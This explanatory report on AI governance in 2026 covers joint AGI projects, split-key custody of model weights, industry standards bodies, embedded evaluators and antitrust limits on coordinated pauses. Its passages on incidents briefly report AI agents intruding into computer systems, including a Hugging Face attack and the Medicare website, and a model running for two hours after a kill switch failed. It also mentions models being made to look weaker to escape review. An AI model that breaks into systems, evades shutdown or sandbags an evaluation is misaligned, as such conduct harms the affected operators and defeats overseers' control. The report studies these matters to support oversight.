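*International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) concludes that radical schemes can win broad support when a technology threatens humanity's existence, but that this support may be "tenuous and cynical". A government can back a plan because it expects a rival to reject it. The plan to centralize control of nuclear weapons failed, and in 1957 governments settled for the much weaker IAEA. Signore Galilei's blog post on the lessons for AI, *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026), suggests that partial, targeted enforcement may be far more feasible than a monopoly.

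Intelsat's success supports Belfield's kind of partnership more than it supports MAGIC. Intelsat worked without the Soviet Union, whose rival satellite network stayed small and did Intelsat's members no harm. A rival to a joint AI project, however, could be the very danger that the project is meant to prevent.

### Splitting the key to a model

Members of a joint project would worry that the country hosting the computers might take the model. The 2026 proposal would encrypt the weights so that unlocking them required two-thirds of the founding members to act together. The notes to Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* suggest a method called Shamir's secret sharing.

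Encryption makes the weights useless to anyone without the key, which is a long secret number. The members can therefore split the key rather than the huge file of weights. Suppose that the key is 7 and that any two of three holders should be able to recover it. A computer picks a random line that passes through 7 when x = 0, such as

y = 7 + 3x,

and gives each holder one point on it: (1, 10), (2, 13) or (3, 16). Two points determine a line, so any two holders can work out where it starts. One point is no help, because lines through (1, 10) can start anywhere.

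To require k holders, the computer uses a curve with k − 1 random coefficients:

y = key + a₁x + a₂x² + … + aₖ₋₁xᵏ⁻¹.

Determining the curve takes at least k points, and any k will do. Real systems also replace each result with its remainder after division by a large prime, so k − 1 holders learn nothing about the key.

With nine founders and k = 6, the United States could not unlock a stored model alone, even if the file were in an American data centre. A thief with five stolen shares could not unlock it either. The project could lose three shares and still recover the model, but any four members could keep it locked by refusing to cooperate, just as they could block its release in a vote.

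A split key does not protect against a copy made before the split. The weights exist in usable form throughout training, and whoever runs the computers might save them. The machine that creates the key could also keep it, although the holders can generate the key together so that no single machine ever has all of it.

The weights are also exposed after unlocking, because a model has to be decrypted before it can answer questions. A model in daily use can therefore be copied whenever it is running, unless the chips keep the weights hidden from their operator. Splitting the key also doesn't stop a member that knows the training method from training a similar model.

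Joint custody is therefore most useful for models in storage, such as those awaiting approval after training or paused by governments. For training, Belfield describes chips that would start a large run only after every party had approved it cryptographically, giving each member a veto before any weights existed. Engineers still have to develop these chips. The 2026 proposal adds switches that would let any founder's leadership shut down the project's data centres, but concedes that the United States would plausibly refuse them.

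### Power, theft and lost competition

The most serious objection is that one project would have too much power. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* argues that if progress becomes fast enough, the first project to build AGI could decide the world's future. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) concludes, very tentatively, that one Western project would probably be worse than several. Rival developers have the expertise to expose one another's misconduct, and they have to sell their best models to keep up. A single project would face neither pressure. It would also work closely with the US government, which makes it easier to imagine a small group using the project to seize power.

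Supporters reply that power is already concentrated. Belfield wrote in 2024 that only four or five technology giants and their partners could train frontier models. A coalition might also restrain the United States better than American institutions could alone, since each member would fear being left at another's mercy. The project could let many companies adapt its models and compete to sell them. The 2024 analysis considers this idea but points out that the project could end the arrangement once it was powerful, whereas a company that stops competing loses its customers.

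The case for a joint project depends largely on what would happen without one. If the United States were about to take over its AI companies anyway, giving allies votes and shares of a key would add checks. But if several companies would otherwise go on competing under regulation, which is closer to the present situation, a joint project would create much of the danger that its voting rules are supposed to contain. The 2026 proposal tentatively favours an international project, but its author has since become more hesitant, partly because ordinary commercial incentives may be enough to make AI reliably follow its developers' intentions.

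The effect of a single project on the risk of theft is harder to judge. Suppose that five companies each have a 10% chance of losing their weights in a given year, and that the risks are independent. The chance that at least one loses them is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. Replacing the five with one project would make a theft less likely if that project's own risk were below 41%, and it could probably afford better security than any of the five. But a successful thief would get a more capable model, and according to the 2024 analysis, a single project might attract earlier and more determined attacks.

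Soviet spies worked inside the Manhattan Project, so it is a poor example for Hausenloy and colleagues to cite as proof that 130,000 people can keep a secret. Belfield mentions one of the spies, Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist with British citizenship, as the kind of case that makes Americans nervous about including allies.

A monopoly might also slow the search for better safety methods. Competing companies have some reason to publish safety research and to look for faults in each other's models, while a single laboratory could spend years on the wrong approach. Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest a network of fewer than ten laboratories, each with its own scientific direction, though this would be somewhat less secure than a single laboratory.

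Another option is Intelsat's approach of hiring outside companies to develop its satellites and making them compete for the contracts. Intelsat also chose geostationary satellites, which stay above one point on the Earth, over the medium-altitude type AT&T preferred. This suited poor countries because the ground stations were cheaper. A joint AI project could likewise pay for a safer design that the market would neglect, but it would have to know which design was safer.

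### Countries outside the project

Hausenloy and colleagues would open MAGIC to every country and share the benefits among its members, but they admit that a wide membership makes secrets harder to keep. All members would take part in the ban on other projects, but only a few would take part in the most advanced research. Belfield would exclude China and other adversaries because of the risk of spying, but offer them edited safety assessments as reassurance. The 2026 proposal would invite China to join, though not as a founder.

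If China were left out, it might respond by merging its own AI projects, working faster and trying harder to steal the joint model. According to the 2024 analysis, this would probably cancel much of the lead that the West would gain by combining its computing power. An allied project would be easier to agree on but might intensify the race, while a global project would need the kind of agreement that failed in 1946.

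The offer to smaller countries is modest. The 2026 proposal would set aside 10% of the equity for countries in good standing, with half divided equally and half by population. If 190 countries qualified, one with 1% of their combined population would receive about 0.08% of the equity, which could still be worth a great deal if AGI were as profitable as its supporters expect. The country could also buy restricted access to the models, and members would promise not to use AI against its sovereignty.

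The country would have no vote on whether a model was safe enough to release, but the project could at least send it test results and incident warnings.

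## Which powers can competing developers pool, and which does each keep?

Developers can share some oversight without merging into one project or waiting for a treaty, and it is in their own interest to do so. When one company's agents break into someone else's computers, governments start questioning all the other companies, and the rules that follow bind even the careful ones.

But developers also compete for customers, staff and chips. A company that shows a rival how it trained its model gives away part of what it sells. Companies that agree to hold back their products may also break competition law, even if they mean well.

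### What developers already share

In 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum to work together on AI safety. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. *Our purpose*, an early statement from the Forum, describes it as one vehicle for discussion and action across organisations. The Forum's information-sharing agreement of March 2025 covers flaws in models and their safeguards, threats such as attempts to steal or manipulate a model, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm.

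Companies reveal little by giving warnings of this kind. Suppose a company finds a prompt that makes its model explain how to produce a nerve agent. The same prompt may well work on other companies' models, since developers train them in similar ways. If the company warns its rivals, they can block the prompt while learning very little about how the company's model works. The Forum publishes little about these exchanges, so outsiders can't judge how much the members tell each other.

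Developers can also test one another's models. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models, with some safeguards relaxed, and published the results. Elon Musk proposed in September 2026 that competing developers do this before release, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). A rival has the skill to find faults and a strong incentive to look for them, but it also has an incentive to exaggerate them and to learn what it can from an unreleased product. A neutral tester therefore seems safer before release.

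Auditors need common criteria as well as common tests. According to OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*, the company supports the Appia Foundation, which will turn international standards into practical criteria for assessing models, infrastructure and applications. An auditor checking a medical program could then reuse evidence about the model it uses.

| Subject | What rivals can share | What each company keeps |
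|---|---|---|
| Threats and flaws | Warnings, and ways to block an attack | Its own security systems and customer data |
| Tests | Methods and pass marks | The weights, and the decision to release |
| Incidents | A form, a deadline and lessons learned | Control of its own computers during an incident |
| Auditors | Qualifications and rules on conflicts of interest | The choice among qualified auditors |
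| Research | Safety methods | Methods that make models more capable |
| Pace of development | Safety conditions, with legal care | The size and timing of training runs |

Safety research is hard to separate from research that improves products. A better way to make a model follow instructions does both, so a company may decide to keep it secret. Companies can also agree on minimum security protections, but if they all used one system to guard their weights, a thief who found a flaw in it could steal the weights of every company.

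### How American stockbrokers police themselves

Several of the 2026 proposals borrow from the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit body that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers. It also licenses brokers, monitors trading for manipulation and resolves disputes, as Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) explains. Its members fund it through fees.

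Federal law requires nearly every firm that trades securities for the public to join FINRA, and more than 3,000 firms belong. FINRA can fine a firm that cheats its customers, suspend its staff or expel it, and an expelled firm must stop dealing with the public. The firm can appeal within FINRA, then to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that regulates financial markets, and finally to a federal court. The SEC must also approve most of FINRA's rules before they take effect.

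In 2024 a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling Alpine Securities until the SEC had reviewed the case. The court thought it was probably unconstitutional for a private body to have the power to shut down a company without government review first.

Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy write in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that FINRA's board is required to have more public members than industry members. They warn that this may not be enough, because public members can develop conflicts of interest over time.

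FINRA also shows the danger of a narrow mandate. Bernard Madoff's firm was a member while he ran the largest known Ponzi scheme. FINRA examined the firm's brokerage business but had no authority to inspect its investment advisory business, where Madoff ran the fraud.

### What Hassabis would copy

Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, would put his industry-funded American standards body under federal oversight. Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. (By contrast, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) likens Amodei's preferred agency to the Federal Aviation Administration.)

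A model would count as frontier if it reached certain scores on benchmarks that the body chose and regularly updated. This would cover small models with dangerous skills, which a computing threshold would miss. Developers might be tempted to avoid a review by making a model look weaker than it is, although Hassabis expects them to value the prestige of being a "Frontier Lab".

Developers would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the assessments had proved reliable, models would have to pass them to be sold in the United States, including foreign and open models. The body would eventually write its own secret tests, so that developers could not train a model to pass them. It could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if the danger were serious enough.

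| | FINRA | Hassabis's framework | Planned Standards Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who belongs | Nearly every broker serving the public, by law | Developers whose models reach benchmark scores | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic lead; membership rules unsettled |
| Who pays | Members | Mostly industry | Not announced |
| Who supervises it | SEC | US government | No government body |
| Strongest sanction | Expulsion from the business | Loss of the US market, once review is compulsory | Not announced |

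A review just before release would have the same gap that let Madoff escape. About 95% of the roughly 1,200 agents in the July incident at Hugging Face ran on an internal OpenAI research model, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. A pre-release review would not have covered that model. Nguyen and colleagues would close the gap by including access to internal models and several years of funding in any agreement, so that a company could not quietly withdraw either.

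Nguyen and colleagues expect that the review body would also become one of the most valuable espionage targets in the world, because it would have early access to every leading developer's models. Inspectors could reduce this risk by testing the models on the developers' premises.

### A Standards Authority without the government

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had discussed a joint standards body before Amodei called for coordination in September, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that the three were working on the idea and that it came from Hassabis's proposal (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026).

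Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies would go ahead without government oversight. They tentatively called the group the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had wanted federal oversight. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, writes that a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the administration. 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, adds that the chief executives of Meta and Nvidia had publicly opposed a federal oversight body. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government got further involved.

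The planned Authority has four main functions, according to 李:

- supporting outside tests of models before release;
- setting rules for how developers report safety and security incidents;
- spelling out how developers should carry out the safety promises they have already made;
- accrediting independent auditors.

The working group had not decided whether the Authority would run tests itself. CAISI already tests models for the government, but some members of the group thought it lacked the resources to test frontier models thoroughly. CAISI could run the tests that need classified knowledge of weapons, and the Authority could run the rest. Unless the two bodies divide the work in some way like this, a developer could seek out the more lenient tester.

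Whoever accredits auditors can influence every audit. The Great American AI Act, the draft bill from June, would have given CAISI this power. According to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, the bill's auditors would also have judged whether a developer's precautions were good enough, and not only whether the developer had followed its own policy. An industry body has less reason than a government one to accredit demanding auditors.

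The companies hoped to launch the Authority by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. None appears to have announced a launch by early December. The strongest evidence is still OpenAI's September statement, which confirms only that the companies were working on it. The details of its functions come from unnamed sources.

If the Authority launches in this form, it will adopt FINRA's funding and expertise without the law that makes FINRA effective. Brokers must belong to FINRA to stay in business, but a developer could leave the Authority and keep releasing models. Customers or insurers might insist on membership, but only if they believed it made models safer.

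### The White House accord

On 29 September President Trump signed a voluntary accord with six companies. The administration and the companies met on 3 December and set dates for carrying it out, Reuters reported. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic took part.

| Deadline | What the companies agreed |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety |
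| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for controls that stop models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent committee of the board meet to review compliance |

The accord includes Meta, which the three companies don't expect to be in the Authority's first round of assessments. But it pools very little. The White House statement refers to each company's "internal standards", so two companies with very different controls could both comply. The companies also have to hire auditors by the end of December, probably before the Authority can accredit any. They will have to choose by their own criteria, and may be reluctant to replace an auditor the Authority later finds unqualified.

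The dates are still useful because outsiders can check whether a company has named an auditor, though they will find it much harder to judge whether the auditor is any good.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, argues that the industry should improve its models more slowly while safety work catches up. He wrote that even an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. He proposed three steps:

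1. Each company gives outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

An embedded evaluator works inside the company and examines its training and daily practice as well as the finished model. If a company promises to monitor every agent that has internet access, a tester who receives only the finished model cannot tell whether the company keeps that promise, but an embedded evaluator can look at the monitoring records and ask the engineers about gaps. Such an evaluator might have noticed the intrusion into the Medicare website weeks before OpenAI did.

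A company that admits evaluators delegates power without pooling it. Each company sets its own terms for admitting them and has no vote on what they find at a rival's office, so competitors don't need to agree with each other. Anthropic committed to this arrangement at once, and OpenAI followed.

According to Holland & Knight, Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside large banks. The evaluators are less independent, because a developer can end a voluntary contract or restrict what an evaluator sees, while a bank must by law let supervisors in and cannot dismiss them for writing a critical report.

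In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi writes that the companies have let evaluators in but have not given them the full access an employee would have, partly to protect their intellectual property. That concern is legitimate, since an evaluator who works at several companies could carry secrets between them. A company could address this concern by letting evaluators read sensitive files on site without copying them, and by publishing a list of what they are not allowed to see.

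Another problem arises when a developer pays its own evaluator. According to *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, an opinion article in The American Conservative, Anthropic hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. If that is right, Accenture has a great deal to lose by annoying Anthropic. A common fund that paid all the evaluators and assigned them to companies would weaken this pressure, and running it would be a good job for a joint body.

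### Why is a joint delay riskier than a joint test?

The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Holland & Knight explain that courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as agreements to fix prices or restrict output, as illegal whatever their effects, and judge most other cooperation by the rule of reason, which weighs its benefits to competition against its harms.

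If rivals develop a test together, each can still release its model whenever it likes, and buyers learn more about the models. A court would probably apply the rule of reason to the collaboration and might well approve it. If the rivals instead agree not to release a stronger model before June, they restrict what customers can buy. A court could treat that agreement as a restriction of output and refuse to consider the safety argument for it.

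Good intentions may do little to protect competitors who agree not to compete, as two Supreme Court cases show. In 1978 a society of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Court held that believing competition is dangerous does not excuse an agreement to suppress it. In 1990 the Court ruled against lawyers in Washington, D.C., who had jointly refused new cases until the city paid them more to defend poor clients, even though many people thought they deserved the money.

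Amodei's second step includes an agreement that falls between a test and a delay. Companies would agree that a model with a certain dangerous capability must pass specified safety checks before they develop or deploy it further. This resembles an ordinary product standard, because any company can proceed as soon as its model passes. It would look much more like a restriction on output if no existing method could get a model through the checks, or if the companies also agreed to cap their computing power.

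Congress has already reduced the antitrust risk of some cooperation. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, courts apply the rule of reason to joint research and to the work of standards bodies. Participants in a joint venture who notify the government also avoid the triple damages that antitrust plaintiffs can normally claim. Holland & Knight consider this protection only partial for agreements on the pace of development. They think a court would view a promise to fund safety research together, with each company setting its own timetable, very differently from a promise to slow down together.

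Miller (2026) reports in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that Amodei asked for an antitrust waiver that would let competitors discuss joint limits. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, was "deeply suspicious" of companies that seek exemptions while lobbying for new rules, Fladgate reports. He warned that people could see this as "moat digging", an attempt to keep competitors out. A waiver would also leave European competition law in place, and the companies sell their models in Europe.

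Government supervision can protect competitors from antitrust liability where good intentions would not. In 1975 the Supreme Court held that antitrust law did not apply to the New York Stock Exchange's fixed commissions, because Congress had given the SEC the power to supervise them. A Standards Authority without a government supervisor could not make that argument. Its founders may therefore be able to agree on tests and incident forms, but would take a serious legal risk if they used the Authority to agree on a slowdown.

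### Coordinated pausing, and the pauses of 2026

*Coordinated Pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) describes how developers could slow down together in response to a specific danger. Developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer pauses certain research and development and notifies the other developers, which pause related work. They then study the danger, put safeguards in place, and resume only when they have met agreed safety thresholds.

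Companies could coordinate a pause in four ways. They could pause voluntarily under public pressure, sign an agreement to pause, let one auditor test all their models and pause if any model fails, or obey a law that requires a pause. Alaga and Schuett find the idea promising but identify antitrust law as a particular obstacle. A shared auditor would not remove that obstacle, because competitors can also break antitrust law by coordinating through a third party. A law requiring the pause would remove most of it, because the companies would be following a government order rather than an agreement among themselves.

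Each pause in 2026 was a single company's decision. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), slowed other development and stopped work on its Astra model, according to Holland & Knight. OpenAI later cancelled the release of another model over safety concerns. *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules* (Grande, 2026) reports that on 30 November the leaders of both companies cited their own companies' decisions to pause the testing and release of models that fell short of their safety standards.

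After the attack, OpenAI took several of Alaga and Schuett's steps: it paused some work, studied the problem and added safeguards. But it paused because of a real attack, not a failed test, no agreement required anyone else to pause, and OpenAI alone decided when it was safe to resume. These pauses show that a leading developer will sometimes accept a delay without a law or a treaty. They are weaker evidence of how long it would hold back if a rival were about to overtake it.

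Companies must also be able to carry out a pause. Fladgate reports that on 20 September an automated kill switch failed and a model ran for more than two hours before engineers stopped it by hand. Rivals could share tests of these switches with almost no legal or commercial risk.

A joint pause would do more than a pause by one developer in the following hypothetical case. One developer is ready to release a model now, and its rival will be ready with a similar one in two months. The leader discovers a dangerous flaw that takes three months to fix, and the rival's model has the same flaw.

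| What happens | Leader releases | Rival releases | Does the flaw reach the public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader pauses and tells nobody | Month 3 | Month 2 | Yes |
| Leader warns the rival, which ignores it | Month 3 | Month 2 | Yes |
| Leader warns the rival, which decides alone to fix the flaw | Month 3 | Month 3 | No |
| Both agree to pause until they have fixed it | Month 3 | Month 3 | No |

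If the leader doesn't warn its rival, it loses its advantage and the public still gets a dangerous model. A warning can achieve the same result as an agreement, at much lower legal risk, as long as the rival makes its own decision. The rival also has a reason to listen, because if it releases the model anyway and somebody gets hurt, it will struggle to convince a court that it took reasonable care.

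An agreement to pause is more useful when the danger is general, for example when AI systems improve their successors faster than anyone can check them. Companies then have no single fix to wait for before they resume, and each has to trust that the others are still waiting. Amodei worries most about this case, and it is also where antitrust law causes the most trouble.

### Who writes the rules, and who is left out?

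The best argument for letting developers write standards is that they know how the models work. They employ many of the people who can test a frontier model properly, and they can revise a test as soon as a new model makes it obsolete. They might also act faster than Congress. Hassabis said in July that he wanted the new body running "before year-end", according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). It apparently had not launched by early December, which suggests that the speed advantage is smaller than he hoped.

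The companies might write rules that suit themselves, by making them either too weak or too expensive for smaller competitors to follow. Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He accepted the need for rules but objected to who was writing them, according to The Straits Times.

A rule can exclude small companies without mentioning them. If testing and audits cost $20 million a year, a developer with $20 billion in revenue spends 0.1% of its revenue on them, while one with $100 million spends 20%. Hassabis would exempt models below the frontier, which protects most start-ups but not a small company whose first very good model reaches the frontier. Fees in proportion to revenue would help more, and so would free access to the common tests.

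Developers of open models have a more specific worry, because Hassabis's framework expects companies to help fix critical flaws after release. Nobody can recall published weights, so a strict duty to repair every copy would ban open frontier models. Such a ban might be justified for a very dangerous model, but it would also remove some of the founders' strongest competitors.

A 1982 case shows how competitors can abuse a safety standard. Officials of a company that made boiler safety devices helped write an engineering society's official interpretation of its own code. The interpretation implied that a smaller rival's device was unsafe, and the company's sales staff used it to discourage customers from buying the device. The Supreme Court held the society liable under antitrust law, even though the society had not meant to favour anyone.

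Rules that specify a result are harder to abuse in this way. For example, a standard could require that a model stay below a certain hacking score even after an attacker has spent a week removing its safeguards. Open and closed models would face the same test, and an open model that was weak at hacking would pass. A closed model might pass more easily because its developer can detect and block attackers, but that would reflect a real difference in risk.

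The Authority's first round of assessments is expected to leave out Meta and many developers of open models, according to 李. This spares them work and scrutiny for now, but if their models become capable enough, those models could later come under rules and benchmarks that the founders have already set. Hassabis proposed a board seat for open-source developers, which would give them a say from the beginning, though the other board members could easily outvote them.

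Nguyen and colleagues would keep industry money out of standard-setting. Neutral funders would pay for defining "safe" and "tested", companies would pay for shared testing equipment, and public-interest institutions would evaluate the models. They would also reserve seats for allied governments, which they expect to be reluctant to accept an American industry body as the judge of international standards. The plan deals with capture better than FINRA's board does, but someone would have to find neutral funders, and companies could refuse to take part while participation is voluntary.

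ARI, an advocacy group, goes further and wants mandatory standards that a government authority ultimately sets. It argues that developers have weakened their safety commitments over the past year. Amodei partly agrees. According to thezvi, he wrote in his second essay on pacing that no one should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution.

An industry body could still start with tests, incident forms and warnings, where the founders gain little by excluding anyone. It should be much more careful about defining a frontier model and accrediting auditors, because those decisions determine who must follow the rules and who checks compliance. The founders could give outsiders a majority of the votes on both before the Authority opens. That will probably be harder once the first benchmark has put a competitor at a disadvantage.
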